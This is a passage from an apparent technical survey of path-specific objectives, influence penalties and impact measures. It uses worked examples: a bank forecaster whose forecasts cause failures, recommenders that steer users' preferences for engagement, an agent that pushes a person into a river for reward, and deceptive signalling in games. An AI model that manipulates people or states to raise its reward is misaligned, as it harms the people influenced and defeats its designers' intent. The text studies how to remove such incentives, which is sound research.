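Independence across hypothetical worlds means that knowing how a user would behave with the reminder gives no information about how they would behave without it. Avin and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that the chance factors of different variables are independent, which does not cover one variable under two actions. The stronger assumption is hard to believe about real people, since someone who loves the service will probably visit with or without the reminder.

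Without any assumption, the designer can only bound the reminder's score. Here the bounds don't show whether sending the reminder is better than sending nothing, because sending nothing scores 0.33, which lies between them. If the reminder's own advert were worth 0.4, the reminder would score at least 0.4, so sending it would be best in every model that fits the data.

Farquhar and colleagues rely mainly on simulation. A simulator's programmer controls the random numbers, so the same simulated user can go through both versions with the same random draws. This gives an exact answer for the simulator, but simulators built on model A and model B would fit real data equally well and lead to different recommended actions. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates a causal model's predictions about interventions, which experiments can typically test, from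 the way it links the hypothetical worlds, a choice the paper calls arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a wrong estimate removes the incentive if it doesn't depend on the action. Suppose the designer draws each user's tastes at random, with a one-third chance that they are narrow, whatever the user does. The reminder then scores 0.42, and sending nothing scores 0.11 instead of the correct 0.33, because the draw leaves out the link between daily use and tastes. The recommender may well choose the wrong action, but it can't gain by changing anyone's tastes.

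Trying to improve this estimate can bring the incentive back. A designer who believes model B might reason that a user who visits daily after a reminder had an even chance of doing so anyway, and that a user who doesn't visit daily had no chance. Estimating tastes from actual visits gives the right average if model B is true. But the estimate then depends on daily use, which the reminder affects. If model A is true, the recommender gets credit for narrow tastes in a third of users, who would all have kept their broad tastes if it had sent nothing.

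## Indifference to influence compared with a penalty on influence

The path-specific forecaster raises the bank's chance of failure from 10% to 18.5% without having any incentive to do so. A designer who cares about the bank might prefer to penalize the forecaster for that increase with an influence penalty, a term subtracted from the objective in proportion to how far the forecaster moves a variable. Researchers who want to limit a system's effects on the world in general use similar penalties, based on what they call impact measures.

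### Three different aims

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish a system that doesn't intend to influence the delicate state from one that tries not to influence it, and from one that tries to keep it constant. Let $Z_a$ be the delicate state after action a, $Z_{\bar a}$ the delicate state under the default, $z_0$ its starting value, d a distance and λ the weight of the penalty. The three aims then correspond to three objectives:

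| Aim | Quantity to maximise |
| --- | --- |
| Not trying to influence Z | $\mathbb{E}[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,]$ |
| Trying not to influence Z | $\mathbb{E}[\,U_a\,] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\,d(Z_a, Z_{\bar a})\,]$ |
| Trying to keep Z constant | $\mathbb{E}[\,U_a\,] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\,d(Z_a, z_0)\,]$ |

In their tutorial, Carey and colleagues sum up impact measures as "(Try to) avoid change" and path-specific objectives as "Don't try to change".

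Two additions of our own to the ice-cream example show the difference. In the first, the person blocking the short path decides to go for a swim. A system trying to keep the person's position constant has a reason to stop them. The other two systems let them go and then take the short path. In the second, the person stays put, but running along the long path would startle them into the river. The path-specific system runs, because in its calculation the person doesn't move. Both penalised systems walk, provided that the penalty is larger than the loss from arriving later.

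A path-specific objective and an influence penalty both require an estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$. The path-specific objective uses the estimate in place of the real delicate state, so influencing that state can't raise the score. The penalty only compares the real state with the estimate, and the utility still depends on the real state. A penalised system will therefore still influence the state whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. Pushing the person into the river raises the ice-cream system's reward from 1 to 10, so a penalty of less than 9 doesn't prevent it.

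### The bank with a penalty

Suppose the designer keeps ordinary training for the bank forecaster and adds λ times the rise in the bank's failure probability. A forecast of p raises that probability by 0.85p, so the expected cost is

$$0.1 + 0.65p - 0.7p^2 + 0.85\lambda p.$$

The predictor's total loss is 0.05 + 0.85λ if it forecasts 1, or certain failure, and 0.1 if it forecasts 0. The best forecast is therefore 1 when λ is below about 0.059 and 0 when λ is above that. No value of λ makes the predictor publish 0.1, the bank's risk of failure if nobody reads a forecast.

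The jump comes from the shape of the ordinary loss curve, which is highest in the middle and falls towards both ends because an extreme forecast makes the outcome more predictable. The penalty adds a straight line, which tilts the curve without changing its curvature, so the lowest point is always at one end. The penalised predictor is still scored against what happens after publication, so a forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 0.158 even without a penalty, which is more than the loss of 0.1 from publishing 0.

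To see which features of the example matter, let the bank fail with probability a when there is no forecast and a + bp when there is one. The expected cost with the penalty is then

$$a + (b - 2a + \lambda b)\,p + (1 - 2b)\,p^2.$$

The jump from one end to the other depends on a strong reaction from depositors, with b above one half. If b is smaller, the curve bends the other way and the best forecast can lie between 0 and 1. It equals a only if

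$$\lambda = 4a - 1.$$

The λ that gives the right forecast is 0.2 for a bank with a 30% risk and 0.6 for one with a 40% risk. The designer would therefore have to know each bank's risk to set the penalty that makes the predictor report it. For a risk below 25%, the formula gives a negative λ, so no penalty produces the right forecast, however weakly depositors react.

Squaring the rise in failure probability doesn't help either. In the original example, it only moves the jump to a λ of about 0.069. The choice of baseline matters more. If the designer measures influence from the 18.5% failure rate that follows an honest forecast, 0.1 is the best forecast for any λ above about 0.68. But to choose that baseline, the designer must already know the honest forecast.

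The penalty does protect the bank, but it does so by making the predictor report zero risk to depositors. With λ above 0.059, the predictor publishes 0 and the bank fails 10% of the time, compared with 18.5% under the path-specific objective.

### What it means not to intend an effect

Farquhar and colleagues take their notion of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, a person intends an outcome of an action if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an onlooker diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The onlooker intends to save the five if they would have left the trolley alone had the five been going to survive anyway. The one person's death is an unintended side effect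 if the onlooker would still have diverted the trolley had that person been going to die anyway.

To make this precise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the chosen action a with a reference set of alternatives. In the simplest case, the agent intends to affect a variable O if some alternative would be at least as good once O had the value that a gives it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(a)\,] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}[\,u(a',\, O = O_a)\,].$$

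The full definition also covers an agent that wants several outcomes at once. It uses the smallest set of variables that would have to be fixed to remove the agent's reason to take action a.

We apply this test to three bank forecasters. The reference set includes all other forecasts, and λ = 0.1 for the penalised forecaster. The third column gives the lowest cost a different forecast could give the forecaster if the bank's fate stayed as it is under the published forecast.

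| Forecaster | Published forecast and its cost | Best alternative with the bank's fate fixed | Intends to affect the bank? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100%, cost 0.050 | 95%, cost 0.048 | Yes |
| Penalised | 0%, cost 0.100 | 10%, cost 0.090 | Yes |
| Path-specific | 10%, cost 0.090 | All cost more than 0.090 | No |

The ordinary forecaster publishes 100% instead of 95% only because the higher number makes the bank more likely to fail. The penalised forecaster also has an intention about the bank, which is to avoid influencing it. It would publish 10% if the bank's risk were going to stay at 10% whatever it published, so it publishes 0% to hold the risk down.

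The result for the ordinary forecaster depends on the reference set. If the only alternative is the honest forecast of 10%, the forecaster doesn't meet the test for intention, because a 10% forecast for a bank that fails 95% of the time would incur a loss of 0.77. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of dependence. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

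The test for an instrumental control incentive does the reverse, keeping the action and giving the variable the value it would have had under an alternative action. If the forecast stays at 100% but the bank's fate is what it would have been under the honest forecast, the expected loss rises from 0.05 to 0.815, so this test does detect the ordinary forecaster's incentive. For the path-specific forecaster, both tests give the same answer whatever the alternatives, because the bank's real fate doesn't enter its objective.

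An agent can be blameworthy for a harm it didn't intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intention, by how much less likely the outcome would have been under another action, with an allowance for that action's drawbacks. On their account, the onlooker is fully blameworthy for the one death. If alternative forecasts have no drawbacks, the degree of blameworthiness for the bank's failure is 0.85 for the ordinary forecaster, 0.085 for the path-specific one and 0 for the penalised one.

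### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested indifference in the ice-cream world, which they call "barging". The agent earns 1 for taking the long path, nothing for a push, and 10 for taking the short path once the person is in the river.

Farquhar and colleagues compared a standard agent with two path-specific agents, one of which took a random action 10% of the time. The path-specific agents used a fixed state as the default, so the calculation left the person on the path. The researchers also computed an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 for a push and represents what the designers really want. None of the agents trained on it.

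| Agent | Behaviour | Actual return | Oracle return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent earns more than the second because it sometimes pushes the person by accident. The gap between its two returns is 0.53, which corresponds to a push in about one episode in twenty. After an accidental push, the agent takes advantage of the change by taking the short path and collecting 10.

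Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. The harm has already happened, and an agent that still refused to use the short path would have a lower oracle return. The result also shows that judging such agents by their actual returns is dangerous, because a developer would then prefer the clumsy agent to the careful one.

If the clumsy agent could pull the person out of the water, an influence penalty for every step the person spent there would give it a reason to do so. The path-specific objective gives it no such reason. The experiment is small enough to work out by hand, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about larger systems.

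### Penalties on changes in users' preferences

In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty on a variable that Farquhar and colleagues would call delicate. Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users' preferences drift towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can increase engagement by steering them there.

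Let $x_t$ be the item a user chooses at step t and $u_t$ the user's preferences at the time. The engagement is the product $x_t \cdot u_t$. Carroll and colleagues measure a shift by comparing this with the engagement the same item would have got under "safe" preferences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,\big].$$

They use two versions of the safe preferences. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. These correspond to the fixed state and the policy baseline of a path-specific objective. Subtracting the two distances with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gives, at each step,

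$$(1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\; x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; \lambda_1\; x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; \lambda_2\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}.$$

Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight. They trained some recommenders to maximise the score over a whole interaction and others, called myopic, to maximise only the next step's score.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | Engagement under initial preferences | Engagement under random-recommender preferences | Sum |
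| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender moved users' preferences into one small region and showed them items that would have had no appeal to them at the start. With the penalty, preferences stayed closer to the safe ones, but engagement was about 30% lower. The penalised recommender was trained on the sum, so it is expected to have the highest one, and the size of the drop in engagement is more informative.

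These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have to learn a model of its users from past clicks, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders inside such a model, built from 7,500 recorded interactions. The penalised recommender then scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, nearly as much as before. But the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimates still ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, which is what a company would need to choose between them. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from steering users, and they point out that not every real setting has this property.

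This penalty is partly a path-specific objective, and Carey and colleagues list the paper under both headings. Two of the three terms value an item by preferences that the recommender did not cause. This only partly cuts the path through the user's preferences, because the user still chooses the item according to their actual preferences. A recommender could therefore raise those two terms by changing the user so that they pick different items. The measure D can also be negative, so it isn't a true distance. For the penalised long-term recommender, engagement is 5.28 under actual preferences and 6.21 under initial ones, so the penalty adds to the recommender's objective instead of reducing it.

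Carroll and colleagues warn against relying on initial preferences alone, since that could produce a system that tries to keep people from changing. Adding the random-recommender baseline allows for some natural change in preferences.

### Penalties that don't name the variable

A path-specific objective protects only the variables its designer has listed. Some impact measures are meant to work without a list. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalise an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals:

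$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could get under auxiliary reward function $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $∅$ is the action of doing nothing. An agent that breaks the equipment in a factory loses the ability to do many things, so it is penalized even if nobody told it to avoid breaking equipment.

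Turner and colleagues used a game in which an agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns of cells on a grid. The agent's side effects are its disturbances to green patterns, which the reward ignores. With a single auxiliary reward function, learned from random exploration, the penalised agent caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of an ordinary agent's side effects on four tasks. It earned less reward than the ordinary agent only on the 63% task. When λ was too large, the agent stopped moving.

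They also tried penalizing an agent for every cell that differed from its starting value, which encourages the agent to keep the world constant. On the three tasks where the world was mostly static, the penalty limited side effects well, but the agent earned less reward. On the fourth, where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show how a penalty can create an incentive to interfere. Their agent gets extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, so it avoids breaking a vase that a later task might need. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. Tasks involving the sushi would then be impossible, so the agent took the dish off the belt in every episode. It left the sushi alone when the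 extra reward counted only tasks that would still have been possible had the agent done nothing. When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

A penalty may need a different default from a path-specific objective. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. If the designer updates the default at each step, the broken vase becomes the default outcome as soon as the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the default from the start of the episode, whereas the ice-cream agent needed an updated one.

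### Constraints on influence

A designer can also forbid some kinds of influence outright. Sahbane and colleagues ran experiments comparing path-specific training with shielding, which rejects any policy that fails a safety check, in this case a check for deception. A player deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the deceiver does not share that belief. This notion of intention is close to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. Shielded training starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with a better one that passes the check in every possible situation.

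Path-specific training and shielding both produced honest play in the game where a weak player can bluff by defending. In the betting game, path-specific training left the signaller with nothing to learn, while shielding ruled out only the deceptive signals, so the signaller learned to report the true number every time. However, shielding requires the designer to define deception, supply an honest policy to start from and check every situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

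A constraint against all influence is much less useful. Carroll and colleagues consider one in their 2024 paper, which compares eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. Their constrained objective maximises people's satisfaction at each moment, but only over policies that leave preferences to develop exactly as they would have done without the system:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \text{inaction}),$$

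where $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at step t. In most of their examples, the only policy this objective counts as optimal is to do nothing. The equivalent constraint on the bank forecaster would be that publication must leave the chance of failure at 10%. The only forecast that satisfies it is 0, which is false.

### When to combine them

In the same paper, Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with what they call the natural-shifts reward, which scores each action by the preferences people would have had without the system. One of their examples counts against indifference. In it, clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned. With invented numbers, suppose a trusting user gives 3 points to clickbait and 2 to a good post, while a disillusioned user gives 1 point to anything. Over ten posts, clickbait scores 3 + 9 = 12 and good posts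 score 20, so a recommender that plans ahead has a reason to preserve the user's trust. If the designer treats trust as delicate and cuts the path through it, the user in the calculation stays trusting, and clickbait scores 30 while good posts still score 20.

Cutting a path removes the reasons to avoid influence along with the reasons to seek it. Adding an influence penalty to the path-specific objective restores a reason to avoid it:

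$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\,d(Z_a, Z_{\bar a})\,].$$

The penalty can be smaller in the combined objective than on its own, because the system no longer gains anything from influence. For the ice-cream agent, a penalty on its own has to exceed 9 to prevent a push. In the combined objective, it only has to exceed what the agent loses by avoiding an accident, for example by walking instead of running. A designer can therefore use a small λ, which is less likely to make the system stop doing anything useful.

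The combination makes most sense when the delicate state is not very stable, so that side effects are likely to be harmful, and when the system can choose among almost equally useful outputs. This is often true of a recommender, since many posts would suit a user about equally well and some would change the user less than others.

It makes less sense for a forecaster. With both terms, the bank forecaster's expected cost is

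$$0.09 + (p - 0.1)^2 + 0.85\lambda p,$$

and the best forecast is 0.1 − 0.425λ, or 0 once λ reaches about 0.24. There is no sudden jump, but any penalty at all makes the forecast too low. With λ = 0.06 the predictor publishes 7.5% and the bank fails 16.3% of the time. A forecaster has only one accurate answer to give, so it can reduce its influence only by giving a less accurate one. If the effect on the bank is too large, it would be better to change who receives the forecast, or to publish none, than to charge the predictor for being read.

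The penalty also makes the system sensitive to errors in the default. Suppose a designer assumes that a user's tastes would have stayed narrow without the recommender, when in fact they would have broadened. A purely path-specific recommender would choose posts for the wrong tastes, but it would gain nothing by making the user fit them. With a penalty, the distance from the default is smallest when the user's tastes stay narrow, so the recommender has an incentive to keep them narrow.

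## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

A recommender trained on a path-specific objective gains nothing by changing its users' tastes, but it may still change them, and in the same direction every time. Suppose the posts that most interest a user, given their current views, would also radicalise the user. A recommender that matches posts to those views will show those posts, and the user will become more radical even though this adds nothing to the recommender's score. Farquhar and colleagues, who give this example, call such influence an incentivised side effect.

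Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already noted that a system can still influence people after its incentive to do so is gone. They still often favored making the system indifferent to changes in people's preferences over giving it an incentive to preserve them, because preferences also change in response to good arguments and evidence.

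### The impact incentive

The instrumental control incentive covers only influence that is a means to utility. Carey and colleagues added a broader concept, the impact incentive, when they revised their paper under the new title *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. Carey's thesis contains a version of that paper. Roughly, a system has an impact incentive on a variable W if doing as well as possible requires moving W away from where a baseline policy would have left it. With π′ for the baseline policy, δ for a measure of distance and c for a threshold above zero, every optimal policy π must satisfy

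$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta\big(W_{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W_{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\,\big] > c.$$

Both values of W use the same chance factors ε. Whether the incentive exists depends on the baseline, distance and threshold, which the analyst has to choose.

Suppose the baseline for the bank forecaster is silence, and the distance is 1 if publication changes the bank's fate and 0 if it doesn't. The path-specific forecaster has a single best forecast, 10%, and publishing it raises the bank's chance of failure from 10% to 18.5%, so the expected distance is 0.085. The expected distance is 0.85 for the ordinary forecaster, which publishes a 100% chance of failure. Both forecasters have an impact incentive on the bank if the threshold is 0.05, but only the ordinary one does if it is 0.1.

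The graphical criterion is looser than the one for instrumental control. A CID permits an impact incentive on W if and only if one directed path leads from the decision to W and another leads from the decision to a utility node:

$$D \dashrightarrow W \quad\text{and}\quad D \dashrightarrow U.$$

The path to the utility node doesn't have to pass through W. If the decision cannot affect W, then W has the same value under every policy. If the decision cannot affect any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which by definition leaves W where it is. When both paths exist, Carey uses the same kind of copying model as in the proof for instrumental control. The best decision makes W equal to 1, whereas a baseline that always chooses 0 makes W equal to 0. (The thesis's printed definition restricts W to variables that the decision cannot affect. This looks like a slip, since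 no impact incentive could then exist.)

In the twin network for a predictor, the answer affects both the actual world state and the score. The actual world state therefore meets the criterion for an impact incentive, even though it has no instrumental control incentive. Cutting paths in the calculation of the score can't change this, because people still read the answer. The diagram rules out an impact incentive on a variable only if the answer can't affect that variable or can't affect the score.

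The broader definition of an incentive to change preferences in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper is similar to Carey's, but it always uses inaction as the baseline and compares probabilities instead of individual outcomes. Suppose that half of all users would come to prefer jazz and half folk if left alone, and that a recommender makes each user prefer the other genre. The probabilities are the same as under inaction, so the recommender has no influence by Carroll and colleagues' definition, although it changes every user's preference by Carey's.

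As Carey notes, though, influence penalties based on probabilities avoid the problem of unobservable counterfactuals. To estimate Carey's distance, an analyst has to know what would have happened to the same user under the baseline, which can't be observed. A company can compare probabilities by randomly assigning users to the recommender or the baseline and measuring both groups. The same trial could show how much influence a path-specific system has in practice, provided the company can observe the variable.

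### When a means looks like a side effect

Whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. Carey illustrates this with an example from the researcher Paul Christiano about a Q-learning system, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, a future state that affects the reward meets the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. But the analyst could treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends only on the present state and the action, so the diagram has no arrow from the future state to the utility. The agent's effect on the future state then counts as a side effect, although the machine and its behaviour are the same.

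A version of this can happen with the bank. Suppose a designer publishes many forecasts, records the average loss that follows each one in a table, and then has a program publish the forecast with the lowest recorded loss. In a diagram of that program, the arrow into its utility comes from the table, and the bank's fate after publication doesn't affect the table, so the diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on the bank. But the table was built from real outcomes, so its lowest loss is 0.05, for the forecast of certain failure, and the program publishes that forecast. Carey concludes that influence without an instrumental control incentive may still be finely tuned to the objective, and leaves the question of how to model such systems to later research.

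### A stand-in for the cut variable

An estimated score can also undermine a path-specific objective when the cut variable is statistically linked to other things that affect utility. Farquhar and colleagues credit Armstrong and Gorman (2021) with identifying this problem. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and earns money when the players buy weapons. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon is the key to winning, and buy it. The designers want to stop the system from exploiting this, so they cut the path through the player's ranking of the weapons. The system then has to predict what the player would buy with their original ranking.

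In the harmless version of the example, the system chooses between an opponent with a longsword and one with a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Losing to either opponent teaches the player how to use a sword, but only losing to the flashy sword changes how the player ranks the two swords. With the original ranking restored, the player is equally prepared to use both swords, considers them equally good and buys the cheaper one. The system therefore gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, as intended.

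Now replace the flashy sword with an expensive mace, again no better than the longsword. A mace requires different skills, so losing to a mace changes both the player's ranking and what the player knows about using weapons. The argument then has four steps:

1. To score the mace opponent, the system must predict what a player would buy after learning about maces but with their original ranking.
2. No player in the data is in this position, because the knowledge and the new ranking always come together.
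3. The data therefore fit a predictor that explains purchases by the ranking just as well as one that explains them by knowledge.
4. If the system has learned the second predictor, restoring the original ranking makes no difference to the prediction, and the system chooses the mace opponent just as it did before.

Some invented prices show how little it takes. Let the longsword cost 5 and the mace 15. Let R be 1 if the player has come to favour the mace and K be 1 if the player has learned to use it, with both 0 otherwise. Suppose the system predicts spending as

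$$5 + 10\,\big[(1-w)R + wK\big].$$

In every real match R equals K, so every weight w between 0 and 1 fits the data perfectly. Under the path-specific objective R is always 0, and the scores depend on w:

| Weight on knowledge, w | Score for longsword opponent | Score for mace opponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 |

The system is indifferent only when the weight w is exactly 0. With any other weight, it prefers the mace opponent unless some other disadvantage outweighs the difference. Nothing in the data would make a learning algorithm settle on 0, so Armstrong and Gorman expect the cut to weaken the incentive in general but not remove it.

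More data may not help much. A large enough dataset will include a few players who learned about maces but kept their original ranking, perhaps including an artist who bought a mace because it looked good and never noticed how powerful maces were. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on a few unusual players.

An experiment could settle this question if it changed one variable without the other, whereas no experiment can settle the problem of the recanting witness. For example, the designers could give some players a lesson in using maces without having them lose to one, then see what those players buy. This would work in the game if the lesson didn't also change the ranking. It would be much harder with a recommender, because nobody can change a user's opinions without also changing what the user has learned.

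The experiment might also show that knowledge does drive purchases. If so, the system's prediction of more money from the mace opponent would be correct, and the money would come through a path that the designers had left open. They would then have to decide whether teaching players to use an expensive weapon is an acceptable way to sell it.

Hiding some of a predictor's forecasts at random avoids the problem, because the system then doesn't have to extrapolate to a combination it hasn't seen. The random draw is also independent of the forecast, so the forecast's influence can't make another variable a proxy for the draw.

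### Replies to the argument

Researchers who had worked on the original incentive concept accepted that a variable without a control incentive can still be influenced, especially if it is statistically linked to utility, but maintained that the concept identifies a system's instrumental goals. They added the word "instrumental" to its name to distinguish influence as a means from influence as a side effect. The reply was that the danger goes beyond side effects, because a system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

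The reply and the rejoinder both seem right, but about different questions. The reply defends the definition, and in a fully specified model, cutting the arrows does remove the incentive, whatever the correlations. The rejoinder concerns what happens when someone tries to train a system with that definition. The game's designers have only a predictor learned from data, and if that predictor uses knowledge in place of the ranking, the system optimises for something other than the stated objective.

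Another reply is to add detail to the diagram. If knowledge is a stand-in for the ranking, the designers can give it its own node and cut the path through it too. The system then can't gain from the mace opponent through either variable. But players' purchases also depend on other things, such as losing equipment in a fight, and each of these could be another stand-in. Every further cut makes the system worse at earning money. With enough cuts, the system would in effect choose opponents at random, and a random number generator would be a simpler way to do that.

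*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* distinguishes a "direct incentive" from "indirect incentives". Removing a path in the planning world removes the direct incentive, but indirect incentives may remain along other paths.

### Cats and pandas

The same discussion produced an example in which a path-specific objective works. A recommender picks five posts to suggest one after another, and the user leaves the site the first time they don't click. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5 and on the first panda post with probability 0.4. If they click on the first panda post, they become so fond of pandas that they click on every later one.

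Five cat posts earn an expected

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

clicks. Five panda posts earn 5 × 0.4 = 2, because a user who clicks once clicks all five times. With the path through the user's opinions cut, each panda post has a 0.4 chance of a click however many came before it, so the five together earn 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66.

| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with opinions unchanged |
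| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts, first click at 40% | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Five panda posts, first click at 55% | 2.75 | 1.16 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas, while a path-specific one shows cats and gets about half as many clicks. The method succeeds here because the required number is in the data: everyone who sees a first panda post still has their original opinion of pandas, so the 40% figure was measured under the conditions the calculation assumes. In the mace example, no player provides an equivalent number.

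In the variation in the table's last row, users are slightly more likely to click on a first panda post than on a cat post. The path-specific recommender now shows pandas, as the ordinary recommender does, and changes users' opinions just as much, although it has no incentive to change them. Removing the incentive protects users only when the post that suits their present tastes is not also the one that changes those tastes.

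If every post on the site changes people's opinions, the recommender will change users' opinions whichever posts it chooses. The only way to prevent this is to replace the site's posts with different ones or show none.

### When training brings a hidden incentive back

Krueger and colleagues analyze the training process instead of the diagram. They study what they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a recommender can become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive present if acting on it would improve performance, and hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. A recommender that learns only from the current click gets no feedback about the benefit of driving users away, so that incentive is present but hidden.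 They asked whether changing the training method could reveal it.

One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, so cooperation suggests that it is responding to rewards in later rounds. With ordinary training, the agents defected.

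Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, with small random changes to the copies' settings. Each learner still optimized only its current reward. But a learner that had been cooperating began each round in the better row of the table, so it tended to score higher at selection. In large populations with frequent selection, the learners often came to cooperate.

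A second test gave the same result for prediction. The learner predicts two random quantities that are both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other zero at the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other quantity's variance from the error at the next step, so it reduces total error over time if that variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training hardly ever led to the false prediction, but population-based training often did.

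These results are relevant to *MONA*, whose agents have no control incentive on later states. If a developer trains many such agents and keeps those that perform best over whole episodes, the selection could favour agents that influence later states, even though no single agent's reward favours that influence.

The incentive can also return without selection. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning, with no population and no weight on future rewards, and in three of five runs the agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This happens because an agent that seldom changes its behaviour mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −½. If its previous move matches its current one a fraction m of the time for both actions, the average reward is m − 1 for cooperating and ½ − m for defecting. Cooperation then looks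 better whenever m is above three quarters, although defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. As in the mace example, a correlation in the data makes the system act as if it were pursuing influence that its objective ignores.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. With N learners and N copies, each learner moves to the next copy after every step and returns to its first copy only after N steps. A learner that cooperates loses half a point, and the full point that results goes to the next learner to enter that copy, so selection no longer favours the learner that cooperated. This works only if the copies do not affect one another.

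In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender. Users of different types arrive in proportion to their loyalty to the service. The recommender shows each user an article and learns from what they click on. Loyalty rises or falls with the user's interest in the article, and seeing an article always increases the user's interest in its topic. Krueger and colleagues based this last effect on the illusory truth effect, the finding that people who have seen a false story before are more likely to believe it.

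Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made them change users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. At lower accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Only fairly accurate recommenders seem to have been able to exploit the incentive, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger one trained the same way would fail.

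Farquhar and colleagues interpret context swapping as a limited kind of policy baseline, because each learner meets users whose preferences other learners have shaped. They give two reasons why it performs poorly over many steps. Learners return to the same copy at regular intervals, which weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also diverge, whereas a proper baseline would restart from the current state at each decision.

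### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective in the same simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They cut the path through users' preferences and left the path through loyalty open. They ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds, selecting among the recommenders every ten steps.

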